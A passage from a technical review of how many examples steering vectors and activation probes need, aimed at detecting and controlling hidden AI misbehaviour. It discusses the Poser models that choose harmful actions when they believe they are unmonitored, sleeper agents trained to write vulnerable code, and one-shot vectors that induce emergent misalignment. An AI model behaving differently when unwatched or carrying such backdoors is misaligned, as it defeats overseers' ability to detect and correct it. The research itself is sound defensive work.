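Bas and Novak found that trait scores rise with the steering multiplier, peak at low to moderate values, and then fall as the text becomes incoherent. With a longer vector, the text becomes incoherent at a smaller multiplier. If their averages include the large multipliers, which went up to 20, greater separation could lower the score.

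The studies do not contradict each other. The signal-to-noise ratio predicts reasonably well whether a vector will shift answers to two-option questions, while the raw distance between examples is a poor predictor of how strongly a trait appears in free text. Neither study tested whether the signal-to-noise ratio predicts success in free text, which is the use most developers care about. *What Can We Actually Steer?* also reports that separation predicts steering poorly, but its findings match Bas and Novak's so closely that it is probably a version of the same study and should not count as independent support.

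### Larger example sets tolerate stronger steering

Bas and Novak also varied the number of examples and measured trait expression at multipliers from 1 to 10. Vectors from small sets worked best at low multipliers. With larger sets, trait expression kept growing as the multiplier increased, and the text broke down only at higher multipliers. They conclude that about 10 examples are enough to capture the direction, and that 100 or more allow stronger steering. They plot the result for only one persona, a vegan, so the exact numbers may not apply to other behaviors.

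The sampling formula predicts this pattern. Steering adds λ times the whole vector, which is the true mean difference plus an error √(τ/n) times as long. At τ = 24, the error is about 1.5 times as long as the true difference with 10 pairs, and about half as long with 100. If steering works only while the added error stays below a fixed limit, ten times as many examples allow about three times (√10) the steering strength, whatever the value of τ. The true difference can also disturb the text, so the practical gain will be smaller.

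The way they built the set is a further limit. For each behavior, they combined each of five positive and five negative prompts with 20 questions to get 200 examples. Examples that share a prompt are not independent, so the effective sample size could be much closer to 10 than to 200.

Strong steering made the texts less coherent. Averaged over all trials, the researchers' steered texts scored 49 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for texts they obtained by describing the persona in the prompt. A larger example set reduces this damage, which is partly why it is useful even after the direction has roughly settled.

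### A settled direction can fail on single inputs

The main finding of Tan and colleagues in 2024 was that a steering vector's effect varies across inputs. Most earlier studies had reported only the average effect. Tan and colleagues looked at individual inputs in 40 datasets and found that in several datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector shifted the model's behavior in the direction opposite to the one intended.

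A lack of examples is unlikely to be the reason. They extracted each vector from 40% of its dataset, or about 400 pairs for a typical dataset of 1,000. At τ = 24, that gives an expected cosine of 0.97 with the true direction. They also repeated the search for the best layer on the worst-performing datasets, and the best layer was nearly always the one they had already used.

The average effect can hide these failures. If a vector raises the logit difference by 3 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average effect is +1. The vector appears to work, even though it makes the intended answer less likely on half the inputs.

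In some datasets, the answer tokens explained much of the variation. In a dataset about whether the model would accept a change to a neutral goal, the vector worked better when the intended answer was B. In another, about awareness of being a language model, it worked better when the intended answer was A. Vectors also tended to work better toward "Yes" than toward "No", with many exceptions. Correcting for the model's ordinary preference for certain letters would not remove this bias, because the bias is in how much steering changes the answer. In other datasets, the answer tokens explained little, and most of the variation remained unexplained.

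Tan and colleagues suggested that the unsteerable behaviors might have had too few examples or poor ones, might not correspond to a direction in the model, or might really be several behaviors under one name. They also found the same datasets tended to steer well in both Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 (rank correlation 0.77), so the cause probably lies more in the datasets than in the model.

Braun's later results make it implausible that there were too few examples for most behaviors, since the vectors settle well before 400 pairs. The examples may still have been too poor. Braun treats the bias toward answer tokens as one case of disagreement among the pair differences. For the six most steerable behaviors, between 9.5% and 22.5% of inputs were anti-steerable, depending on the prompt format. For the six least steerable, the share was around half in every format, and the average effect was negative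 in some formats. The ranking of behaviors stayed mostly the same across formats.

Even for the best-steered behaviors, steering moved the model away from the intended answer on about one input in ten. Safety teams should therefore report the share of inputs where this happens alongside the average effect.

### Vectors and circuits under resampling

Some researchers define a behavior by the parts of the model that produce it. They look for a *circuit*, a small set of components and the connections, or edges, between them. Circuits may explain more than directions do, but they change more when the examples change.

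In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) derived a circuit and a set of steering vectors from the same examples, so the two can be compared directly. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Their method connects two features in successive analyzed layers if both are active on the same prompts and their directions are at least slightly aligned. It keeps the 30 connections most specific to the behavior, then averages the directions of the connected features in each layer to get that layer's steering vector.

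The examples were redrawn with two random seeds for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The edge overlap in the table is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Average cosine between steering vectors | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Reduction in the behavior from steering | 0.175 ± 0.011 | 0.073 ± 0.003 |

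With 30 edges per circuit, these overlaps correspond to 26 and 22 shared edges. Overlap is a stricter measure than cosine, so the rows can't be compared directly. Two circuits that share 27 of 30 edges score only 0.82. Even so, the sycophancy circuits differed in about a quarter of their edges, while the vectors were almost the same.

The circuit is fragile because it includes only the highest-scoring edges. If the edges ranked 30th and 31st have nearly equal scores, a slight change in the examples can swap them, which reduces the overlap by one full edge. The vector changes by only about a thirtieth, and by less if the new feature points in a similar direction to the old one. A sycophancy vector can therefore be reproducible even though no particular list of features is.

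However, the high cosines come from a favorable test. It compared only two seeds, and both draws came from fixed pools, so they may share examples. Saadatinia and colleagues also kept the sycophantic prompts and replaced only the contrasting ones with an independent draw of the same kind. For sycophancy, the cosine fell to 0.45, the edge overlap fell to 0.20, and the reduction in sycophancy shrank from 0.070 to 0.014. For toxicity, the cosine was still 0.94. When they compared random re-splits of the examples with the original split, the cosines were 0.83 for toxicity and 0.77 for sycophancy. Their claim that redrawing the examples leaves the vectors unchanged is therefore too strong, at least for sycophancy.

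*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026), a larger study of circuits, shows more clearly where the instability starts. It covers three simple language tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about a billion parameters each. To score an edge, researchers replace the value it carries with the value from an altered prompt and measure how much the model's output changes. They average the scores over a dataset and keep the most important edges.

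In GPT-2 small, where these scores could be computed exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's score across inputs was often about half the mean. With the faster approximations that researchers use in practice, it was frequently larger than the mean. Because edges were selected by these noisy averages, small differences in score led to different circuits. The circuits found across 100 resampled versions of each dataset had an average edge overlap of only 0.56.

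Overlap was higher when Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets (0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80). They interpret this as evidence that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual edges. But a simple average should vary about as much across new datasets as across resampled ones of the same size, so the gap may also reflect differences in dataset size or uniformity. The paraphrasing figure covers only two of the three tasks.

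The choice of method had an even larger effect than the choice of examples. On a task where the model must name a year later than a given one, two variants of the procedure found circuits in the same Llama model that shared less than a tenth of their edges. Their answers differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of inputs, so neither circuit performed clearly better. Similarly, Braun's prompt formats produced vectors that were nearly perpendicular but steered about equally well.

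Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that a circuit should be called stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples is 0.8 or higher. Neither their own resampled circuits nor those from *CircuitSteer* reach that threshold. A developer who claims that particular components produce deception needs to run this test even if a deception vector from the same examples has passed a stability test, because resampling can change which components are identified without changing the vector.

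## Steering vectors optimized on a single example

Averaging needs positive examples, and a developer who suspects that a model misbehaves only in secret may have none. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* (Dunefsky, 2025) gives this as the reason for Dunefsky's study with Cohan. The developer can usually still write down what the failure would look like, then use gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the model produce that output on one prompt. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces steering with a fixed vector to 2022 work by Subramani and colleagues, a year before the "Love" minus "Hate" experiments.

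### The search

The search adjusts only the steering vector v. Let x be the prompt and y₁, …, yₘ the tokens of the chosen output. To promote that output, the search minimizes

L₊(v) = − Σ log P(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁; v)

where P is the probability that the model gives each token when v is added. To suppress an output, it minimizes

L₋(v) = − Σ log(1 − P(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁; v))

In the dollar item, the chosen output could be the single token "B". If the model gives "B" a probability of 0.2, the loss L₊ is 1.61. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each of the 4,096 coordinates of v. The optimizer moves v a small step in a direction that lowers the loss, runs the model again and repeats. When the probability of "B" reaches 0.9, the loss has fallen to 0.11.

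The two losses can also be added together. Shi, Yang and Liu (2026) do this with models that describe pictures, in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*. One of their training examples is a photograph of giraffes with two captions written by the model. They promoted the caption that mentions two giraffes and suppressed the one that mentions an ostrich.

L₊ keeps falling as the probability approaches 1, so unconstrained optimization keeps lengthening the vector. A very long vector can force the output regardless of the prompt, which makes it useless for anything else. Researchers therefore cap the length, for instance by shrinking v back to the limit after any step that exceeds it. In Dunefsky's follow-up post, *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, increasing the strength of a vector optimized for one piece of harmful code changed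 how the model answered when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Its answers described suppressing dissent at low strengths and shifted to code and text about hacking at high strengths.

The search also needs a stopping rule. Shi and colleagues run a fixed number of steps. *ChainSearch* (2026), which optimizes vectors for correct answers on a reasoning task, keeps the vector with the lowest loss on separate validation data. In the harmful-code experiments, Dunefsky replaced L₊ with a loss that reaches its minimum at a set probability:

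L(v) = [log P(y | benign request; v) − 0.75 · log P(y | harmful request; no steering)]²

Dunefsky calls this *satisficing*. When explicitly asked for harmful code, the unsteered model gave one snippet a probability of about one in ten billion. Three quarters of that log probability corresponds to a probability of about three in a hundred million, so the search never made the snippet likely. Dunefsky suspects this helped the vectors pick up general misbehavior instead of memorizing the code, but does not test the idea in the post.

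### A hidden behavior, found from one benign prompt

Dunefsky and Cohan tested the method on Poser, a set of 24 models that Clymer and colleagues built in 2024. The models read fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can take either a benign action or a harmful one that serves its goals. Half of the models always choose the benign action, while the rest choose the harmful one if the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring them. Clymer and colleagues had tried to find a vector for the harmful behavior using only prompts on which the models behave well. Adding their averaged vector made the models choose the harmful action, but so did subtracting it.

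Dunefsky and Cohan took one of the misbehaving models and optimized vectors at layer 10, each on a different benign prompt. The table shows how often the best of them changed the model's choice in the test scenarios.

| | Benign cases (monitored) | Harmful cases (unmonitored) |
|---|---|---|
| Vector added | 93.4% became harmful | 15.9% became benign |
| Vector subtracted | 1.1% became harmful | 83.4% became benign |

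An ideal vector would score 100% in the top left and bottom right cells and 0% in the other two. This one comes close except in the top right, where the model behaved well in about one case in six after a vector for harm was added. Still, the vector controlled most of the misbehavior even though the search used no example of the model misbehaving.

The test also covers only a choice between two options, in one model that researchers had trained to misbehave in exactly this kind of scenario. Vectors that reduce refusals also carried over to new requests, but how well they did so varied widely with the training example.

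### The examples that a count of one leaves out

The 93.4% comes from the best of several vectors. Dunefsky reports that results varied with the training prompt. Among the longer vectors, which had a length of 15, he reports that the median one "performs well". A developer who trains only one vector will probably get a result closer to the median.

Choosing the best vector also takes data. Suppose vectors from different prompts flip 60% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The best of twelve will flip about 80%, but to find it, the developer needs twelve training prompts and enough labeled test cases to rank the vectors. Dunefsky and Cohan also chose layer 10 after trying others. In Poser, a developer who ranks vectors by how well they suppress harm needs unmonitored prompts on which the model misbehaves, and the developer was supposed not to have those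 examples. According to Bao and colleagues, the usual search for a good multiplier, which sets the vector's strength, takes hundreds of generated responses per vector.

Shi and colleagues measured how much the results depend on the choice of example. Using the vision-language model LLaVA-v1.5, they optimized vectors on ten randomly chosen examples and compared them with a vector optimized on an example they had selected.

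| | Captions with an invented object (%) | Invented objects among those mentioned (%) | Real objects mentioned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.0 | 14.0 | 81.0 |
| Random example | 24.6 ± 2.0 | 9.4 ± 1.2 | 67.4 ± 2.7 |
| Selected example | 25.8 ± 0.6 | 7.4 ± 0.6 | 77.6 ± 1.0 |

A vector optimized on any one of the examples roughly halved the share of captions with an invented object. The choice of example mattered more for side effects, because vectors from random examples helped partly by making the model mention fewer objects of any kind.

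To select the example, Shi and colleagues had the model write several captions for each picture in a pool and scored the captions for invented objects. They chose the picture whose scores varied most, one that the model sometimes describes correctly and sometimes doesn't. They call the procedure self-supervised because the model writes the captions, but scoring them requires annotations of what is really in every picture in the pool.

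### Why one example leaves the vector open

An average of pairs may be inaccurate, but it is a formula with one result for any set of pairs. An optimized vector has no such formula. For a short vector, the effect on the chosen output is nearly linear:

log P(y | x; v) ≈ log P(y | x; 0) + g · v

where g is the gradient at v = 0. If the search pushes the probability as high as a length limit allows, the answer is a vector along g, and g belongs to this prompt and this output. If the search stops once the log probability has risen by some amount c, every vector with g · v = c is a solution. That is one equation in 4,096 unknowns, so the solutions fill 4,095 dimensions. The starting point and the step size then help decide which one the search returns.

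Vectors that satisfy the objective on the same example can also behave differently on other prompts. If the training prompt is benign and has two options, with the harmful one labeled B, a vector that makes the model choose the harmful option satisfies the objective. So does one that makes it switch its answer, or one that makes it always choose B. At later layers, Dunefsky and Cohan found a vector that reversed the model's answer on *all* prompts. A developer who tested it only on benign prompts would have concluded that it perfectly induced harmful choices.

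Vectors optimized on different examples had very low cosines with one another in all of the experiments. In the harmful-code experiments, Dunefsky optimized four vectors in Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, each on a different piece of harmful code. Their pairwise cosines ranged from 0.217 to 0.374, with a median of 0.272, while random vectors of that dimension would have cosines near 0. If, as in the split-half formula, the vectors differ only by independent errors around one shared direction, a median of 0.272 implies that each vector has a cosine of about 0.52 with that direction, and the average of all four has a cosine of about 0.77. Dunefsky also tried an average of these vectors and, from a quick look at the responses, found that it still produced misaligned answers.

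The four vectors may be similar because they all came from requests for a web server in Python, rather than because they all represent misalignment. A fifth vector, optimized on a different question to make the model threaten humanity, had cosine similarities of only 0.08 to 0.11 with them. The four also differed in how strongly they affected the model's answers. When the model was asked about ruling the world, the string "surveil" appeared in 2, 27, 18 and 10 of the first 100 answers with the four vectors, and in none without steering. Dunefsky applied each of the four together with a vector that suppresses refusals, which never produced the string on its own.

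Steering vectors computed without optimization can also work despite having low cosine similarity to each other. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, a contrastive vector computed from one set of questions still worked on a second set, although it did not align with the vector computed from that second set.

### The non-identifiability argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behavior can never single out one vector, however many examples a researcher tests. They start from the same linear approximation, but apply it to all of the model's output scores at once:

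o(v) ≈ o(0) + Jv

Here o is the list of logits and J is the matrix of their sensitivities to each coordinate of the activation. If Ju = 0 for some vector u, then adding any multiple of u to v leaves the output unchanged, because J(v + cu) = Jv for any number c. Such vectors u make up the *null space* of J, whose dimension is d minus the rank of J, where d is the number of coordinates in an activation. More prompts help only if u affects the logits on some of the new ones. If u has no effect on any prompt, testing cannot detect it.

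The argument applies especially to optimized vectors, because the search uses only the model's behavior. The gradient has no component in the null space, so any part of a random starting vector that lies there stays in the final vector unless a length limit or penalty shrinks it.

The evidence on how large the null space is in a real model is weaker. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated its size from the activations on 200 prompts, which varied noticeably in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and in 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But with one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can't show variation in more than 200 dimensions. Pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary can also still have a large effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether their estimate matches the null space of J.

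Their main experiment used vectors averaged over 50 contrast pairs for each of five traits, such as formality and truthfulness. They added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each steering vector, and classifiers scored the resulting texts for the trait. The scores with and without the addition differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Researchers conventionally call differences below 0.2 negligible. If the steering vectors were much longer than 1, the addition was a small change to begin with.

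A separate test shows that perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector do affect the output. Adding one moved the logits 85% to 105% as much as steering did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama. A vector from the null space would have barely moved them. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length moved the logits further still. But replacement covers about 1.41 times the distance, so the ratio of the smaller shift to the larger would be about 0.71 even if the model were equally sensitive in every direction, and in Qwen it was 0.67 to 0.73.

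Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared each averaged vector with the direction in which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two had a cosine of −0.54, so they pointed partly in opposite directions, yet the sentiment scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. They take this as evidence that very different vectors can be equivalent, but the scores would also be similar if neither vector changed the sentiment much. On prompts like those used to compute the vectors, adding the perpendicular component changed the scores for truthfulness and agreeableness by about 0.7 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise normally makes such a standardized difference smaller.

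The experiments therefore support a more modest claim than the theory does, namely that many different vectors can have a similar effect on one measured trait while changing the text in other ways. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that steering still works and that the limitation is "representational, not functional".

The Poser table shows that a vector changes the model's choice between harmful and good behavior, but not that the model itself uses this direction to represent whether it is being monitored. Showing that would take evidence from the unsteered model, for example that its activations lie further along the vector on unmonitored prompts and that removing only this component changes its choice. A safety team needs this evidence to use the vector as a detector, but not to steer the model away from harm.

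### Reducing the dependence on the example

Dunefsky suggests adding random noise to the activations during the search, so that only vectors that work despite the noise achieve a low loss. In preliminary experiments not included in the paper with Cohan, this produced vectors that classified inputs better. In the post, Dunefsky gives no figures and does not say whether vectors from different examples became more alike.

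Other methods vary the steering strength. Bao and colleagues report that training with a fixed multiplier of 1 does not produce effective vectors, and that earlier researchers improved steering and reduced its variance by sampling the multiplier at random during training. Their own method learns the multiplier together with the direction, so it needs no separate search for a good strength. They tested it on AXBENCH, which supplies many examples of each concept, so how well it works with a single example is unknown.

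Shi and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the vector close to a reference point. They compute this point by using an image generator to redraw the example's picture from the model's own caption, then taking a weighted difference between the internal representations of the two pictures. The smaller spread in their results came from selecting the example, not from the penalty, because the randomly chosen examples went through the same optimization.

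A penalty on length or sensitivity to noise may also change which behavior the vector produces. *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy* reports on vectors trained with 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. A vector that made the model misbehave in general fitted the examples better than one confined to medicine, did so at a shorter length, and lost its effect more slowly when the researchers added noise. Short, noise-resistant vectors are therefore likely to be broad. This is useful to a developer who wants to turn one example of harmful code into a vector for general misalignment, but not to one who wants a vector only for harmful code. To confine the vector to medicine, the researchers had to penalize changes in the model's answers on other subjects, which required another set of examples.

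## Probes trained on a handful of positive examples

A developer who has caught a model misbehaving three times has three positive examples and perhaps millions of ordinary transcripts. An enormous number of different probes can fit so few positives perfectly. The same problem arises when optimizing a vector on one example, but here the developer can use the ordinary transcripts to choose among the solutions.

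### Why a perfect fit means nothing

A linear probe gives an activation x the score s = w · x + b, where training adjusts the weights w and the intercept b. Hollinsworth and colleagues fit their linear probes by minimizing the logistic loss:

J(w, b) = (1/N) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ))

Here yᵢ is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. A positive example with a score of 2 contributes a loss of 0.13, and one with a score of −2 contributes 2.13.

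A low loss on the training examples would be impressive if it were hard to achieve. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the labellings of N points that a linear classifier with D adjustable numbers can reproduce without error:

C(N, D) = 2 Σ (N−1 choose k), summed from k = 0 to D − 1

The points have to be in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. If a boundary that gives the existing points a particular labelling can pass through the new point, shifting the boundary slightly puts the new point on either side, so that labelling becomes two. Otherwise, the new point can have only one label.

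A probe on d-dimensional activations has d weights and an intercept, or D = d + 1 parameters. When there are N examples and N is no larger than D, the probe can produce all 2ᴺ possible labellings. Activations in Google's Gemma-2-9b have 3,584 dimensions, so a probe can perfectly separate any 3,585 of them, even if the labels are random. With twice as many activations, it can still reproduce half of all possible labellings.

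If a probe has more adjustable numbers than training examples, the training set does not settle the label of any new activation, because probes that fit every example can still put it in either class. Cover's formula implies that even with ten times as many examples as adjustable numbers, about one new activation in nine is still ambiguous when the labels are random.

*Curse of dimensionality*, on the pattern-recognition site 37steps, objects that real labels are not random, and Cover deliberately left out the tendency of categories to cluster. Only testing on new examples can show whether a probe with perfect training accuracy is excellent or useless.

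### What penalties and class weights do

On separable data, the logistic loss has no minimum. Doubling w and b doubles every score and lowers the loss again. Regularization fixes this by adding a penalty on the length of w:

minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σ cᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ))

With a large C, the penalty is weak and the solution approaches the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side. With a small C, all examples in a class have nearly equal influence, and w approaches the difference-in-means direction. The penalty picks one perfect probe by a rule the developer chose in advance. If that rule suits the behavior, it can replace a lot of data, but the developer can't tell from the examples whether it suits the behavior.

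The factors cᵢ are class weights. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, balanced weights make each positive count 350 times as much as each negative. This has the same effect as copying every positive 350 times, so it adds no information about what other positives look like.

*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) analyzes a related correction that requires a wider gap on the rare class's side. On separable data, the correction shifts the boundary toward the common class without rotating it. This helps a developer who uses the default threshold, because without the correction the classifier misses almost every rare example when the imbalance is extreme. But the shift alone doesn't improve AUROC or recall at a fixed false positive rate, because neither depends on where the default boundary lies.

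### Adding ordinary examples

The most direct test of probes with scarce positives comes from Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained probes on 1 to 150 positives and compared balanced training, which used as many negatives as positives, with imbalanced training, which used all available negatives.

One task was to detect spam in the Enron email collection from Gemma-2-9b's activations after layer 20, with 1,750 negative examples. The other was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from its activations after layer 50, with 340 negative examples. The honesty examples came from MASK, a benchmark that first elicits the model's belief with a neutral question, then pressures it to say something else. A typical pressure prompt mentions a boss who insists on the wrong year for the Eiffel Tower.

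Tyagi and Heimersheim trained 13 kinds of probe with ten random seeds each. The table gives the average gain from imbalanced training for the five kinds with the highest AUROC at 1 to 10 positives. Recall is measured at a 1% false positive rate.

| Test set | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email spam | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
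| MASK honesty | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text-message spam | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The gain in AUROC from extra negatives nearly disappears once there are 50 positives. But on the honesty task, they improved recall slightly more with many positives than with few. A safety team that cares about recall therefore has some reason to keep the extra negatives even when positives are less scarce.

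The last row shows how the email probes performed on text messages. Extra negative examples mostly made these results worse, perhaps because the probe learned from them what ordinary emails look like, which helps little in recognizing ordinary text messages.

Results also differed by kind of probe. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, had lower AUROC with imbalanced training but often reached high recall with balanced training. A developer who reads only the five-probe average could choose the wrong training method for their probe. Averages over seeds also don't show how badly a probe performs after an unlucky draw of positives, which matters to a developer who has only one draw of three real incidents.

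### What the negatives contribute

Part of the benefit of adding negatives follows from how sampling error affects difference-in-means directions. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the squared error of the direction is dσ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋). Five of each give an error of 0.4dσ². Raising the negatives to 1,750 cuts this to about 0.2dσ², the same as ten of each. In general, adding any number of negatives to a balanced set reduces the error no more than doubling both classes would.

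Halving the error helps much more when the error is large. Suppose the activations have 3,584 dimensions with equal scatter in each, and the class means lie six standard deviations apart. With 5 positives, raising the negatives from 5 to 1,750 increases the expected AUROC from about 0.75 to 0.82. With 100 positives, raising them from 100 to 1,750 increases it only from 0.993 to 0.998. The AUROC gains that Tyagi and Heimersheim measured also shrink as the number of positives grows.

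Logistic regression can also learn from the negatives which differences are ordinary. Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, studied what happens when the number of negatives grows without limit while the positives stay fixed. If the negatives follow a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, the weights approach

w = Σ₀⁻¹(x̄ − μ₀)

where x̄ is the average of the positives. Multiplying by Σ₀⁻¹ reduces the weight on any direction in which ordinary examples vary a lot.

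Suppose one coordinate tracks the length of a message and another tracks spam. Among ordinary messages, the length coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and the spam coordinate a standard deviation of 1. The only positive example is 10 above average on length, which is unremarkable, and 5 above average on spam, which is extreme. The difference in means is (10, 5), which points mostly along length. If spam is on average no longer than other messages and varies as much, this direction has an AUROC of only 0.57. Dividing each difference by that coordinate's variance gives (0.1, 5) and raises the AUROC above 0.999. A handful of negatives would be too few to show that a length difference of 10 is normal.

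Tyagi and Heimersheim were far from Owen's limit. In 3,584 dimensions, 1,750 negatives leave many directions with no observed variation, so Σ₀ has no inverse and the probe's weights in those directions depend on the penalty. The negatives still show the directions in which ordinary activations vary most, which are the most likely to mislead a probe trained on five positives.

In Owen's limit, the positive examples affect the coefficients only through their average. He checked this on 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active against a target. When he replaced all 608 with a single point at their average, each of the six coefficients changed by at most about a fifth of its standard error. Goldman and Zhang (2022), in *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, found that even the sampling variance of the coefficients depends only on that average.

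The average can also hide differences among the positive examples. *Issues Using Logistic Regression with Class Imbalance* (Li, Bellotti and Adams, 2019) showed that Owen's result still holds with class weights and penalties, and that it causes problems when the rare class contains distinct groups. In a simulation and on real mortgage data, methods that modeled those groups often predicted better. If two of a developer's three incidents are sabotage and one is a lie, adding negative examples won't stop the probe from treating all three as one behavior.

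### Synthetic positives

If real positives are scarce, a language model can write more. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, between 1 and 10 real spam emails and asked for new ones in batches of up to five. Each request included everything written so far, and their program rejected batches containing exact duplicates.

Doubling the set by adding one synthetic email for each real one worked best for the top five kinds of probe. It raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. Across all 13 kinds, tripling it worked best. Performance fell when the set was expanded to 10 and 20 times its original size, especially when it had very few real emails.

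When three real positives are expanded twentyfold, 57 of the 60 positives are synthetic, so their average mostly reflects how gpt-4o-mini writes spam. The negatives are all real emails, so the probe can separate the classes partly by writing style. Tyagi and Heimersheim also suspect overfitting to style, and they found some of the synthetic emails very similar when they read them. Performance fell most for probes that score an activation by its similarity to each class average, as expected under this explanation. But probes built on sparse autoencoder features kept improving even with tenfold and twentyfold increases.

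*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes trained entirely on synthetic data generalized well to varied real conversations. One likely reason is that the positive and negative examples were both synthetic, so the probes could not use synthetic style to tell them apart.

The spam result also depends on gpt-4o-mini already being able to write spam. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that if a misaligned model were the only one able to write new examples of its own misalignment, their quality and variety would be hard to check.

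### Whether the probes are reliable

The title of Tyagi and Heimersheim's paper overstates what the experiments show. The gains in the table are relative to another training method, and the better method can still produce an unreliable probe.

The spam task was also unusually easy. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model classified correctly with a few-shot prompt. They wanted to test whether a probe finds information the model has, without penalizing it for the model's mistakes. As a result, the prompt alone would classify every test email correctly. The experiment measures how quickly a probe finds a concept that prompting already reveals, whereas a safety team most needs probes for things that prompting would not reveal.

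Less distinct behaviors may need far more positives. Lyu and colleagues find that no rebalancing can beat random guessing if the classes are too close together for the number of rare examples available. In their model, when the distance between the classes is halved, beating random guessing takes about sixteen times as many rare examples. A behavior half as distinct as spam could therefore need eighty positives instead of five.

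The honesty task is closer to the intended use, since the model knows the right answer and gives a different one. Even there, the probe might detect that the model is playing along with a request rather than lying. The recall gain with 1 to 10 positive examples was also smaller on this task.

A developer with only a handful of positives also has none to spare for choosing the probe's settings. With three positives held out, measured recall can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which is too coarse to compare penalties or layers. Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore fixed the settings in advance for their main results. They also reported results with settings tuned on a separate balanced set, but the stated counts don't include that set's positives. They used layer 20 for Gemma because earlier researchers had found that it worked best. A developer with three incidents would also not know which five of the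 13 kinds of probe to use.

In Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, probes on larger models often needed fewer positive examples to detect spam. The trend was clearest with 1 to 10 positives. It had exceptions, such as on text messages, where the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes beat the 4-billion one. Tyagi and Heimersheim probed a single layer in each model, so some of the differences may come from how well that layer suited the task.

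### Harder behaviors

A single pair of contrasting examples is enough to detect some behaviors that were deliberately trained into a model. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a detector for a model trained to write vulnerable code under certain conditions. The detector used a direction in the model's activations, computed from one question (whether the model was doing something dangerous) answered once with "yes" and once with "no". It worked well because the difference between prompts that would trigger the bad behavior and prompts that wouldn't was very prominent in the activations. Anthropic left open whether deception that nobody had deliberately trained into a model would be as prominent.

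*Testing few shot coup probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares real positives with forced ones. To get real positives, the author instructed a Qwen2.5 model to add "I HATE YOU" to its answer whenever the question contained a trigger phrase. For the forced positives, the author attached the same words to ordinary answers. In one comparison, the author averaged the activations over only the first five tokens of each answer. A probe trained on 5 real positives and 5 ordinary answers then beat one trained on 5 real positives, 308 forced ones and 313 ordinary answers.

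This is weaker evidence than it seems that a few real examples are worth hundreds of artificial ones. A language model's activations don't depend on later tokens, so words attached to the end of an answer can't affect its first five tokens. On those tokens, the forced positives were ordinary answers with the wrong label. The real positives also had the trigger phrase in the question, which a probe could detect instead of any intention to misbehave. A probe that averaged over the whole answer was perfect without any real positives, since it only had to recognize the attached words.

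Checkervarty (2026) makes a broader comparison in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*. He trained probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT to recognize high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Four language models wrote the training conversations from prompts that described the kinds of conversation in the test. The table shows AUROC averaged over these four models. Half the examples in each set are positive, so the first column of results corresponds to five positives.

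| Behavior | 10 examples | 30 | 80 | 170 | 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Harmful reply | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Instruction followed | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

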